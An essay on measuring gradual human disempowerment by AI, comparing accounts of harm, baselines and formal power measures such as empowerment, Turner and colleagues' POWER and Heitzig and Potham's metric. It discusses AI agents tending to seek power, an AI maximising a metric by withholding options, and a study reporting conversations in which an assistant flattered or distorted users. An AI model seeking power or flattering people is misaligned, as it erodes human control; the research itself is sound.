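Arrow's demand for completeness has some practical justification, because a government choosing between two retraining schemes has to fund one of them, even if neither gives translators more effective freedom than the other. The changes that matter most for gradual disempowerment may also be the hardest to rank. For example, the dominance rule cannot rank a change in which people lose heating but gain entertainment.

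Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, accepts that a dominance ranking will leave many pairs undecided but thinks it can still be useful. It may be enough to compare the lives of the very rich with those of the very poor, or to assess a change that improves or worsens every aspect of life. If we add a range of acceptable weights, we can rank more pairs as the range narrows.

This seems the right response, because completing a ranking does not supply the missing information. If an official uses Arrow's rule with *p* at 0.6 to conclude that Ana was freer before, the conclusion depends on a guess about what she will want. The incomplete ranking at least shows that we need to find this out. The official can still use a guess to decide which scheme to fund, but should not report the result as a measured loss of freedom.

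The strongest results come from pairs that effective freedom does rank. When Ana's agency fails, we can conclude that she has less freedom than she started with, even though one of her remaining occupations is new. Effective freedom does not measure the size of her loss, which would require utilities or some other numerical scale.

### Who selects the admissible preferences?

Ranking two sets by effective freedom requires every ordering to agree, so admitting one more ordering can leave a pair unranked. Suppose Ana might come to want undemanding work that she can do at home, and would then put editing first. {T, E} is better than {L, C, T} under that ordering, so we can no longer conclude that she lost freedom when the agency failed. Excluding an ordering can let us rank a pair that was unranked. If we dismissed the income ordering as unworthy of a literary translator, {L, C, T} would rank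 above {T, E, G}.

Puppe discusses a proposal to use the preferences of everyone in society. This avoids favouring any one view of what makes a good life, but it ranks very few pairs in a diverse society. If five people each have a different one of Ana's five occupations as their first choice, effective freedom reduces to set inclusion. A short list of reasonable preferences could rank more pairs, but whoever draws it up may leave out unusual preferences, which was Sugden's objection to measures of opportunity in general.

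Sen distinguishes two sources for the weights we use to assess a person's standard of living, and the same distinction applies to preference orderings. "Self-evaluation" uses the person's own values, while "standard-evaluation" uses values that most people in the society share. He thinks the better choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. His example of standard-evaluation is a study of poverty in Britain by Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley, who used questionnaires to find out what people regarded as necessities and found considerable agreement. A similar survey could identify what people expect from a working life. It would suit a comparison of opportunities across a whole profession, but would be less suitable for deciding whether Ana herself had lost anything.

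Self-evaluation seems the better starting point for an individual, but her present preferences are not enough, because effective freedom is supposed to cover what she might want later, which she may not be able to foresee. Sen also warns that people in hopeless circumstances may stop desiring what they cannot have, so we should also include the preferences Ana had before her options changed.

We may not need a complete list of Ana's possible preferences to assess a particular loss. T belongs to both {L, C, T} and {T, E}, so the original set offers at least as much effective freedom unless she might prefer editing to each of literature, contracts and teaching. We can ask her whether she might, without asking her to weigh craft against income.

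## When losing options counts as a harm

After her agency fails, Ana has less effective freedom than she started with. This loss isn't necessarily a harm, since people often lose options without anyone thinking they have been harmed. Someone who marries, for example, gives up the option of marrying anyone else.

*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) distinguishes being in a harmed state from harming, which means bringing that state about. If Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose, the broken nose is the harm, and Ann is responsible for it because she threw the stone. A measure of lost options mainly concerns the harmed state, so it could show that translators are in a bad position without showing that a publisher or an AI company had harmed them.

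### What each account of harm compares

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person to the extent that it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, describe this as the most popular account of overall harm. To apply it to Ana, we compare her present options with those she would have had if machine translation had not improved.

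The account counts some failures to benefit as harms. In a case that Unruh discusses, Batman plans to give Robin some golf clubs, tries them out and keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would have been if Batman had never tried them, but he has hardly been harmed. The account also misses some harms when something else would have caused the damage anyway. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) imagines that Jim breaks a man's arm just as Joe was about to tear it off. The man is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, yet a broken arm is plainly a harm. Competition between firms often creates such cases. If a publisher stops hiring Ana because its rivals are about to undercut it with machine translations, she might have lost the work whatever that publisher did.

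On the temporal account, a person suffers harm if she is worse off than before. The usual objection is that a doctor who slows a dying patient's decline would count as harming her, because she is worse off after the treatment than before it. Unruh replies that the patient is in a harmed state but the doctor did not put her there. *What it means for an event to harm* also defends using a person's past as the baseline, as part of the view that an event harms people by causing them to be worse off. A more serious difficulty is that someone born with a painful condition has never been better off, so the temporal account implies that she suffers no harm.

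Non-comparative accounts avoid this difficulty by counting anyone who is badly off as harmed. For options, the obvious threshold is Raz's adequate range. We would then only need to compare Ana's options with that threshold, not with her earlier options. But these accounts don't count losses that leave a person above the threshold. In Unruh's example, a professor with a very high IQ takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She is still very intelligent, but she seems to have been harmed. Unruh therefore combines the two approaches, so that a person suffers harm if she is badly off or if her well-being is lower than before.

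Matthew Hanser thinks of harm as an event, the loss of some amount of a "basic good" such as sight or intelligence. Basic goods make many kinds of reasonably happy life possible. Literary translation is too specialised to be a basic good, but the ability to earn a living might be one, and Ana still has that. Hanser also counts being prevented from gaining a basic good as a harm. Rabenberg thinks this is too broad, because warming a room harms Bob if it prolongs his cold, but not if it merely stops a pill from turning a healthy Bob into a bodybuilder. Rabenberg concludes that preventing a benefit is a harm only if it leaves the person poorly off in that respect. By this test, blocking a translator from opening an agency could harm her if she had no other work, but not if she were already prosperous.

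Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, distinguishes a setback to someone's interests from a wrong, which violates their rights. He thinks the criminal law should be concerned with harms that are both setbacks and wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* gives one of his examples of a setback that is not a wrong, in which a rival drives someone out of business by selling a better product. Ana's case may be similar. Losing her work translating novels sets back her interest in doing it, but her clients had no obligation to keep hiring her.

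These accounts require different comparisons:

| Account | Ana suffers harm if | What we need to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | she is worse off than she would have been | her present situation and the one she would have had |
| Temporal | she is worse off than before | her present and past situations |
| Non-comparative | she is badly off | her present situation and a threshold |
| Loss of a basic good | she has less of that good | two amounts of one good |
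| Setback to interests | one of her interests fares worse | two states of one interest |

We cannot reach an overall verdict with the counterfactual and temporal accounts unless we can rank the two situations. With the accounts based on basic goods and interests, we can identify a particular loss without ranking them, but we would still have to weigh that loss against Ana's gains to decide whether she was worse off overall.

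### Harm when the outcomes are incomparable

Formal definitions of harm usually assume that we can put a number on every outcome. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define an event as harmful if it causes a person's utility to fall below a default level. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares the utility a person receives with what she would have received under a default action. It counts shortfalls as harm and surpluses as benefit, and keeps the two totals separate. The separate totals distinguish a treatment that cures some patients and injures others from one that does nothing, even when their average results are the same. But neither definition applies to Ana's move from {L, C, T} to {T, E, G} until we put numbers on those sets.

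On one view, Ana has suffered no harm, because harm requires being worse off and {T, E, G} is not worse than {L, C, T}. But she has not benefited either, because {T, E, G} is not better, and the two sets are not equally good. An official who recorded only harms would therefore make the same entry, "no harm", for Ana, whose working life has been transformed, and for a colleague whose options have not changed.

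Another response is that it is indeterminate whether Ana was harmed. Pitcovski and Peet describe a driver, Ruth, who plans to toss a coin to choose her road at the next junction. One road leads to treasure and the other to a gang that would enslave her, but she dies before reaching the junction. They suggest that if the rest of her life would have been worth 5 on one road and −5 on the other, the value of her death is indeterminate between those extremes. We can represent Ana's case in a similar way, although the uncertainty there is about how to value what did happen, rather than about what would have happened.

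Recall that *p* is the probability that Ana will care about craft rather than income. With the evenly spaced utilities used earlier, moving from {L, C, T} to {T, E, G} changes the value of her options by

(5 − *p*) − (4 + *p*) = 1 − 2*p*

If we accept any *p* from 0 to 1, this could range from a gain of 1 to a loss of 1. If the agency then fails and leaves her with {T, E}, the total change from her original set is *p* − 2, a loss of 1 to 2. She has clearly lost, and only the size of the loss is indeterminate.

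Whether "indeterminate" is the right word depends on why we cannot rank the sets. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* defines incommensurability broadly enough to cover vagueness, parity and strict incomparability. If "better" is vague, it makes sense to say that Ana's harm is indeterminate. If her sets are strictly incomparable, it is false that she is worse off, and a range of numbers would misdescribe her situation.

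We can avoid this problem by asking whether Ana was harmed in some respect, rather than overall. Unruh gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. She may be better off overall, but the twisted ankle is still a harm. Similarly, Ana has lost the option she would value most if she cared about craft, and gained the one she would value most if she cared about income. We can recognize both the loss and the gain without deciding which matters more.

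The drawback is that almost any change harms someone in some respect. Rabenberg accepts that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers a harm, though not a severe one. We would learn little about disempowerment from a list of every such harm, so we would have to decide which respects matter and how serious each loss is. We also cannot always add the harms together. Unruh compares Ann, whose welfare has fallen from 15 to 5, with Bob, whose welfare has always been −5. If we subtracted Ann's loss of 10 from the 5 she still has, we would get −5 and conclude that she was as badly harmed as Bob. That calculation mistakenly combines a comparison with the past and a comparison with a neutral level of welfare.

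The philosopher Alastair Norcross would drop the question of whether an act really harms someone and compare the act with its alternatives. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the usual view that some acts do harm people. Norcross's approach would suit a researcher who only wants to describe how Ana's options have changed, but it is less helpful to a court that has to decide whether she has a claim.

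Lost options can also be hard to compensate for. Goodin (2010), in *Compensation and redistribution*, explains that compensation normally aims to restore the situation before the loss. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, which concerns people from small island states who lose their homelands, argues that this is impossible for some goods, because neither a substitute nor help in pursuing something else makes up for losing them. If literary translation and money are incomparable for Ana, there may be no payment that leaves her exactly as well off as before. A court could still award her something, but it could not justify the sum as the exact value of what she lost.

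For most purposes, it seems best to report harm in particular respects alongside any gains, and to claim an overall harm only when the ranking supports it. This is more informative than reporting "no harm" and does not require inventing a total.

### Choosing a baseline

Even when we can rank two option sets, the verdict depends on which situation we choose as the baseline. Ana's actual set is {T, E, G}. If publishers would have stopped commissioning literary translations even without AI, she would now have {C, T} without AI. If a levy on machine translation could also have paid for some literary translation without removing any of her new options, she would have {L, T, E, G} with the levy.

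| Baseline | Ana's options | Her effective freedom now, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The past | {L, C, T} | Incomparable |
| No AI | {C, T} | Greater |
| Best available distribution | {L, T, E, G} | Less |

If Ana cares about income, she is better off than in a world without AI, because she can run an agency. If she cares about craft, she is no worse off, because she would teach in either case. She is worse off than under the levy if she cares about craft, and no worse off if she cares about income. So the same set of occupations can be a gain, a loss or neither, depending on the baseline and on what she cares about.

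The past is the easiest baseline to observe, and it suits claims for compensation. But it may give too much weight to advantages people gained by luck or at others' expense. Goodin notes that redistribution, unlike compensation, aims to change the earlier distribution rather than restore it.

A no-AI baseline comes closer to isolating the effect of the technology, but nobody can observe a world without AI, and we could imagine several versions of it. Publishers might have cut their lists, or a fashion for foreign fiction might have doubled them. People also disagree about which alternative is relevant. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who dies after an automated system misses an operable brain tumour. The family compares the outcome with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, so the right comparison is with other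 outcomes under the same policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, and they see making such disagreements explicit as a strength of their definition.

The third baseline comes from *Freedom and its Distribution* (Schmidt 2013), which distinguishes being unable to do something from being made unfree to do it. Someone is made unfree only if another person could foreseeably have brought about a better, available distribution under which she would have had the option. Ana is unfree to translate literature if the levy was feasible and fair, but merely unable to if no such policy was possible.

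Raz's view of harm also depends on what people should have. Tahzib explains in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that Raz thinks we can harm people by denying them what we owe them, even if they are no worse off than before. Since he thinks governments owe their citizens an adequate range of options, a government that fails to provide one harms them. Tahzib points out that if we define harm this way, we need to know what people are owed before we can tell whether they have been harmed, so we cannot use the harm to explain what they are owed. Schmidt's baseline has a similar limitation. Someone who uses it to show that AI has made translators unfree has already assumed that a different distribution would have been better.

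No baseline is right for every purpose. A court assessing compensation might use the past, an economist studying the effects of AI might use a world without it, and a legislature choosing between policies might use the best available distribution. We should state which baseline we are using and keep to it throughout the argument.

### How a series of changes can conceal a loss

Even if everyone agrees to use the past as the baseline, we still have to decide how far back to look when change is gradual. Suppose machine translation first changes Ana's options from {L, C, T} to {T, E, G}. Later, machines take over editing and clients stop using small agencies, but some publishers start commissioning human translations of novels again, so she now has {L, T}.

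The table shows how her best option in each period ranks among all five occupations.

| Period | Options | If she cares about craft | If she cares about income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {L, C, T} | L (first) | C (second) |
| 2 | {T, E, G} | T (second) | G (first) |
| 3 | {L, T} | L (first) | L (third) |

Between periods 1 and 2, Ana loses if she cares about craft and gains if she cares about income. Between periods 2 and 3, the reverse is true. Neither change is a loss of effective freedom. But her period 3 set, {L, T}, is her original set, {L, C, T}, without contract work. It is worse than the original because it is no better if she cares about craft and worse if she cares about income. An agency that compared each period only with the one before would not report this loss.

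A person's options can get much worse without any step counting as a loss. Suppose publishers stop commissioning novels and schools stop hiring, but agencies become viable again, so that Ana has only {G}. Then agencies fail and schools start hiring, leaving her with {T}. Moving from {L, T} to {G} is worse for craft and better for income, and moving from {G} to {T} is better for craft and worse for income. Ana started with three occupations and now has only one of them, yet effective freedom ranks no step as a loss. Neither does set inclusion. A simple count of occupations would show a loss, but it would also treat her first two sets as equal.

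The problem in the sequence above is that incomparability, unlike equality, is not transitive. This differs from the familiar worry that people overlook small harms until they add up. Feinberg discusses accumulative harms, which require special rules because each contribution may be minor. If each of a hundred changes harms Ana a little, we can add up the harms, but the sequence above has no measured losses to add.

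The simplest remedy is to keep comparing Ana's options with those she had in period 1. This comparison shows the loss in period 3 and another in period 5. It shows no ranked loss in period 4, because {G} is better than her original set if she cares about income. The results also depend on the starting period. If records began in period 2, {L, T} would not count as a loss, but {G} would, because Ana could already run an agency in period 2 and has since lost the chance to teach.

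A more thorough method compares every period with every earlier one. Ana's five periods form ten pairs. The later set is worse in five pairs, better in none, and incomparable in the other five. All four pairs of neighbouring periods are incomparable, so the usual method, which compares only neighbouring periods, misses the loss.

Both remedies require us to keep detailed records of what people could once do and to judge old and new options by the same preferences, which becomes harder as time passes. A reference point from 1950 would include jobs that nobody now wants and omit jobs that nobody had yet thought of. Comparing every pair also makes many years after an unusually good one look like losses. Accounts of harm face a similar difficulty. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argue that Unruh's hybrid account misclassifies temporary benefits, and Unruh has replied. If Ana has one exceptional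 year and then returns to normal, we probably should not say that she has been seriously harmed just because her options used to be better.

We could reduce this problem by requiring the earlier situation to have lasted for some time, or by updating the reference point every decade while keeping the old one for comparison. Discarding the old one would bring back the original problem on a longer timescale. Both approaches require us to judge which past matters, but this seems better than a rule that can miss the loss of nearly everything.

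The sequence also makes it hard to measure how severe a harm is. As a very simple starting point, Unruh suggests multiplying the amount of well-being lost by how long the loss lasts. A fall from 100 to 50 for ten years would score 500. For Ana, we have no agreed units, and the date her loss began depends on which period we compare with.

### When people choose to delegate

So far, Ana has lost her options because of other people's decisions. People also give up options voluntarily, for example by letting an AI system handle work they used to do themselves. If they can take the work back whenever they like, they may have lost nothing. But if they forget how to do it, or the alternatives close down, the option may disappear.

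Feinberg holds that a setback is still a setback when the person consents to it, though consent affects whether it is a wrong. If Ana knowingly gives up translating contracts and later regrets it, the decision may have harmed her without anyone wronging her. Seana Shiffrin's non-comparative account gives consent a larger role, because it defines harm as a state that seriously conflicts with a person's will. Rabenberg objects that people can harm themselves deliberately, so an act can accord with a person's will and still harm them.

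Approval is weak evidence that people have consented to a long-term loss. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that a conversation might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Some people who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The ratings could mean that people like being misled or flattered, or that they really want to defer to the AI.

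The study does not treat all delegation as disempowering. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but can use GPS has lost a skill, yet may be just as able to act on her values. The study judges disempowerment by whether she understands her situation and whether the results reflect what she cares about. This is a reasonable test of a single decision, but it does not measure how many options she has left. A person could pass this test with only one occupation available.

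Suppose someone had offered Ana each of the changes from {L, C, T} to {T} as a voluntary exchange. She might have accepted them all, since none left her with a worse set than she had before, but she would have refused to exchange {L, C, T} for {T} directly. Her agreement to each step therefore does not show that she agreed to the overall result, unless she could foresee it.

One person also cannot consent for another. A law firm that adopts machine translation is making a choice about its own work, but if enough firms do the same, Ana can no longer translate contracts. Each firm may have acted within its rights. If so, on Feinberg's view Ana has suffered a setback but has not been wronged, and anyone who wants to prevent such losses needs a reason other than the firms' wrongdoing.

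### People born after the change

Suppose Mira grows up after these changes and can only teach. On the temporal account, the loss of literary translation, contracts and an agency does not harm her, because she never had those options. If harm always required a decline in someone's own life, a loss of options would stop being a harm once everyone who remembered the old options had died.

The counterfactual account avoids this result if Mira would have existed anyway. She has {T} and would have had {L, C, T}, so she is worse off. But large social changes affect who meets, when they have children and therefore which children are born. If AI had developed differently, Mira might never have existed. In that case, if her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the change made her worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

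Gardner (2014) compares two mothers. Alice causes her son Alex to have poor health. Barbara chooses an embryo with a gene that leads to equally poor health, and it becomes her son Billy. Both boys have lives worth living, but Alex would have existed without the poor health and Billy would not. Gardner thinks we can object to both mothers' actions on grounds of harm. Feinberg disagrees about cases like Billy's. He argues that a child cannot complain of being wrongfully conceived unless its condition is so bad that it would have been better off not existing.

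Many losses of options do not raise the non-identity problem. If universities close their translation courses when Mira is ten, she already exists, and we can ask what she could have done if the courses had stayed open. Hanser's account also applies if the closures prevent her from gaining a basic good. The problem is most serious for changes that began long before she was born.

Threshold accounts apply whether or not Mira would have existed otherwise. On Raz's view, a government that owes her an adequate range of options harms her by failing to provide it. Unruh's hybrid account also implies that she has suffered a harm if having only one occupation leaves her badly off. But if Mira has {T, E, G} and this range is adequate, neither account implies that she has suffered a harm, even if earlier generations had many more options.

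We also have to decide whose preferences to use. Mira may have no interest in translating novels because she has never met anyone who does it. We could miss the loss if we judge her options only by preferences formed after the change, but if we use only Ana's, we might treat a career Mira finds pointless as essential to her freedom. Using both sets of preferences would be fairer, although it would leave more pairs of option sets unranked.

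Even if we cannot say that the change harmed Mira, we may be able to say that she has less freedom than Ana had. Comparing their options does not depend on whether Mira would have existed without the change. A government could therefore find that each generation had less effective freedom than the last, and have good reason to act, even if it could not identify anyone who was worse off than they would otherwise have been.

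## Formal measures of human power over outcomes

We can compare generations of translators by listing their occupations, but nobody can list everything that the citizens of a country could do. Some AI researchers therefore start from a model of the world. The model specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each person in each state, and the probability that those actions lead to any other state. From this they calculate a single number for a person's power. A single number ranks every pair of situations, including pairs such as {L, C, T} and {T, E, G} that effective freedom leaves unranked. Any such measure must therefore include an assumption that determines how those pairs are ranked.

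### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that does not refer to anyone's goals. They called it "empowerment". They thought of the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions going in at one end and a later state of the world coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the largest amount of information that the actions could carry into the later state. For *n* steps from a starting state *s*, we can write the definition that Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give as

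E(*s*) = max I(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ; *S*ₙ)

Here *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the person's actions and *S*ₙ is the state after the last one. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, including at random. I is the mutual information between actions and state:

I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(*S*) is our uncertainty about the later state if we don't know what the person did, and H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we do. The difference between the two is large if the person's actions decide what happens, and zero if those actions have no effect.

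Suppose Ana is certain to get any occupation she chooses from her option set. Her empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of occupations, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for both {L, C, T} and {T, E, G}. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes channel capacity as essentially a count of the different states that a person's actions can produce. Without chance events, empowerment therefore ranks option sets exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule does.

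Empowerment is lower when the results of a person's actions depend partly on chance. If Ana has two ways of looking for work, each aimed at a different occupation, and each always leads to the occupation it is aimed at, her empowerment is 1 bit. If each leads there 90% of the time and to the other occupation 10% of the time, her empowerment is 0.53 bits. If each leads to either occupation half the time, it is zero.

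Using the measure doesn't require knowing what Ana wants, but it does require deciding which outcomes count as different. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes this as choosing a "sensor", which selects the parts of the future state that count. If the sensor registers only Ana's occupation, she has three outcomes. If it registers which author she is translating, she might have hundreds, and she would lose nearly all of them if literary translation were no longer an option.

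Empowerment also depends on the number of steps, *n*, over which it is measured. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) construct a small environment in which empowerment depends on whether *n* is odd or even, so it never converges as *n* grows. They also describe two states that have the same empowerment for every *n*, although only one lets the agent choose an early outcome without restricting its choice of a later one. They acknowledge that a version of empowerment based on whole sequences of states might avoid such results.

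### POWER

Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and wrote their measure of it in capitals, as POWER. In their model, a goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. The optimal value V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward that an agent could expect from state *s* onwards, with each later step discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Then

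POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)] over a probability distribution of reward functions

The formula leaves out R(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent cannot control where it starts. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step.

If Ana can move into any of her occupations at once and stay there, her POWER is the average value of her best occupation. Suppose we know nothing about her goals and draw each occupation's value independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One occupation then gives a POWER of 1/2, two give 2/3 and three give 3/4, so her two sets tie again. If we instead give her craft goals with probability *p* and income goals otherwise, POWER becomes Arrow's rule, which gives a complete ranking that depends on *p*.

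POWER accounts for when options are available, which a simple count does not. If Ana can teach every year, but her only other work is interpreting at a festival held every second year, her POWER is 7/12 with γ close to 1. Teaching alone would give her 1/2, and two occupations available every year would give her 2/3.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends heavily on the distribution. If the distribution includes only the goal of being shut down, an agent that has been shut down has the maximum POWER. They therefore take any distribution and compare states across every version of it that attaches the same rewards to different states. A state that offers a copy of all the options of another, perhaps under different labels, has more POWER than the other in at least as many of these versions as it has less. For example, {T, E, G} contains a copy of {L, C} if we relabel L as T and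 C as E, so most versions rank it higher, although inclusion cannot rank the two sets.

This result is less useful for measuring a particular person's power. It gives each version equal weight, and Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others. If Ana loves translating, it doesn't matter that she would prefer {T, E, G} under most rearrangements of her tastes. Since {L, C, T} and {T, E, G} each contain a copy of the other, the theorem ranks neither above the other.

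POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best way to pursue its goal. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some choice of numbers will win. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a second version, which uses the plans that a limited agent would actually find. They compare a state with two easily found outcomes to a state with three outcomes, two of which can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. A perfect planner usually has more POWER in the state with three outcomes, but a learner who has found only the easy outcomes has more in the state with two.

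### Heitzig and Potham's measure

Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure of human rather than AI power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They want AI systems to use it as their objective, so that the systems would act to increase human power without having to guess what anyone wants.

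They begin with a list of goals a person might have. A goal *g* is a set of states, such as all the states in which Ana works as a literary translator. The model includes a prediction of how she would behave if she had that goal, mistakes included. Her capability C(*g*) is

- 1, if she has already attained the goal;
- 0, if the world has reached a final state without it;
- otherwise, γ times the expected value of C(*g*) at the next step.

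C(*g*) is therefore the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, discounted for delay. If γ is 0.9 and she would certainly become a literary translator in two steps, C(*g*) is 0.81.

Her individual power combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I = log₂ Σ C(*g*)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is the reliability parameter. When ζ is above 1, a goal she could attain half the time counts less than half as much as one she could always attain.

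Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Under the neutrality axiom, power depends only on the capabilities, not on which goals they belong to. Adding an unattainable goal to the list must leave power unchanged, and shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase it. Power over two unconnected parts of life must add up. Together with some more technical conditions, these axioms determine the formula up to the choice of unit and the value of ζ, which can be any number greater than 1.

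Neutrality makes the ranking complete. If the list contains Ana's five occupations and she can be certain of entering any that are open to her, her earlier and later sets both give her 1.58 bits. As with counting, dividing literary translation into several goals would raise the earlier score. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and the risk that someone could manipulate the list. They suggest making every state in the model a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But whoever builds the model still decides how many states to distinguish.

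We can avoid that decision by comparing the capabilities goal by goal. If each of Ana's capabilities was at least as high before a change as after it, then so was her individual power, whatever ζ is and however we weight the goals. If she can be certain of getting any occupation open to her, this comparison gives the same results as set inclusion, so it cannot rank {L, C, T} against {T, E, G}.

Another difficulty is that C(*g*) measures whether a goal comes about, even if the person had nothing to do with it. If the listed goals include living in a heated home and having enough to eat, and a government run by machines provides both regardless of what Ana does, her capability for each is 1, just as if she had secured them herself. The 2025 version reduces this problem by requiring that every possible course of events fulfil exactly one goal, so at most one goal can be certain regardless of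 what she does. The 2026 version does not require this, so anyone who uses it to detect relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control little, has to choose the goals carefully.

### Three certain goals or eight uncertain ones

Suppose Ana can choose among three occupations and be certain of getting the one she wants. A reform would replace them with eight others, but she would get the one she aimed for only half the time, and otherwise would end up in one of the other seven at random. We can leave out goals she has already attained, since they would add the same amount to both sums. Her individual power is then

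Three certain goals: log₂ (3 × 1^ζ) = log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits

Eight goals at even odds: log₂ (8 × 0.5^ζ) = 3 − ζ bits

The reform leaves her power unchanged when ζ is about 1.42. It increases her power to 1.8 bits if ζ is 1.2 and reduces it to 1 bit if ζ is 2. All the axioms hold in both cases.

Heitzig and Potham prefer a ζ of 2, partly for reasons of symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power. If each goal instead has a probability of 1/*k* whatever she does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*. They regard the first person as all-powerful and the second as at the mercy of nature, so the two scores should be equally far from zero on opposite sides, which happens only when ζ is 2. This is an elegant way to choose a scale, but it doesn't measure how much Ana minds uncertainty. An adventurous person might reasonably prefer the eight occupations.

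The other two measures both favour the three certain occupations, at least if we draw the values for POWER independently and evenly between 0 and 1:

| Situation | Empowerment | POWER | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three certain occupations | 1.58 bits | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| Eight at even odds | 0.60 bits | 0.67 | 3 − ζ bits |

In other cases empowerment and individual power can conflict completely. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a person with four possible goals and an assistant that controls what her actions do. The assistant can give her a board of seven switches that have no effect on her goals. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Alternatively, the assistant can freeze the switches and let her pursue her goals. She could then reach one of the four goals at one of the three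 steps, or none, for 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the board, and she could attain none of her goals.

The conflict is usually milder. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Empowerment and individual power ranked roughly four in five pairs of states the same way. But every outcome in these environments was one of the person's goals, so no case resembled the useless switchboard, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that this makes the two measures more likely to agree.

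### When more options reduce measured power

Heitzig and Potham's measure can rank a set below one of its own subsets. They consider a person who sometimes picks the wrong option from a menu. If there are *k* options and β measures how rational she is, she picks the one she wants with probability

e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1)

Each extra option adds a goal she might attain, but makes it less likely that she will attain any given goal. Her power is greatest when

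*k* ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β at 3 and ζ at 2, a menu of 19 options gives her the most power, 2.40 bits. A menu of 3 gives her 1.31 bits and a menu of 100 gives her 1.51. An AI system that maximised her power would therefore withhold 81 of the 100 options, even though the full menu includes the 19 it would offer. With ζ at 1.5, it would offer about 38.

Nineteen options is still a long menu, and she would pick the one she wanted only about 53% of the time. When ζ is 2, the optimal menu is always one from which people get what they want about half the time, unless β is very low. Few people would say that this menu gives them the most power.

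The result also depends on the assumption that a longer menu always causes more mistakes. In research on choice overload, the effect of a longer menu varied with the options and the chooser. If Ana can sort a hundred occupations by pay and subject, she may make no more mistakes than she would with nineteen. The formula alone therefore does not show that shortening a menu has increased anyone's power.

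### Power across people and over time

To measure the power of a population, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual scores:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

The sum is over all people, and ξ (xi) determines how much priority the least powerful receive. Someone with very little power adds a lot to the sum, while someone with a great deal adds almost nothing, so making a powerful person even more powerful hardly changes P.

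The formula gives special protection to a person's last bit of power, which is a guaranteed choice between two goals. When several people have one bit each, reducing one person's power to zero always lowers P, even if up to 2^ξ − 1 others gain unlimited power. With ξ at 1, as in the 2025 version, that limit is one person. For example, if Ana and Ben have one bit each, P is 0. If Ana loses hers, P falls below 0 however much power Ben gains.

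But with ξ at 1, this protection fails once two people benefit. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have one bit each, which makes P about −0.58. If Ana loses her last bit while Ben and Carla rise to three bits each, P increases to −0.32. To protect her against gains by a million other people, ξ would have to be about 20. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, but in a whole society a low ξ doesn't protect anyone's last choice from the combined gains of many others.

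P also falls whenever the population grows, since every additional person with limited power adds to the sum. A population of two people with one bit of power each scores 0, and a population of three such people scores −0.58, although nobody has lost any power. We would have to correct for this before comparing a country's score across generations.

A more serious problem for studying gradual disempowerment is that P combines measures of what each individual can do separately. To calculate one person's capabilities, Heitzig and Potham average over the goals that everyone else might have. In a close election between two parties, whichever party a voter supports has about an even chance of winning, because hers is one vote among millions. If an AI system instead chose the government by tossing a coin, her chances and her individual power would be about the same. This is true of every voter,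 so P would barely change if democratic elections ended.

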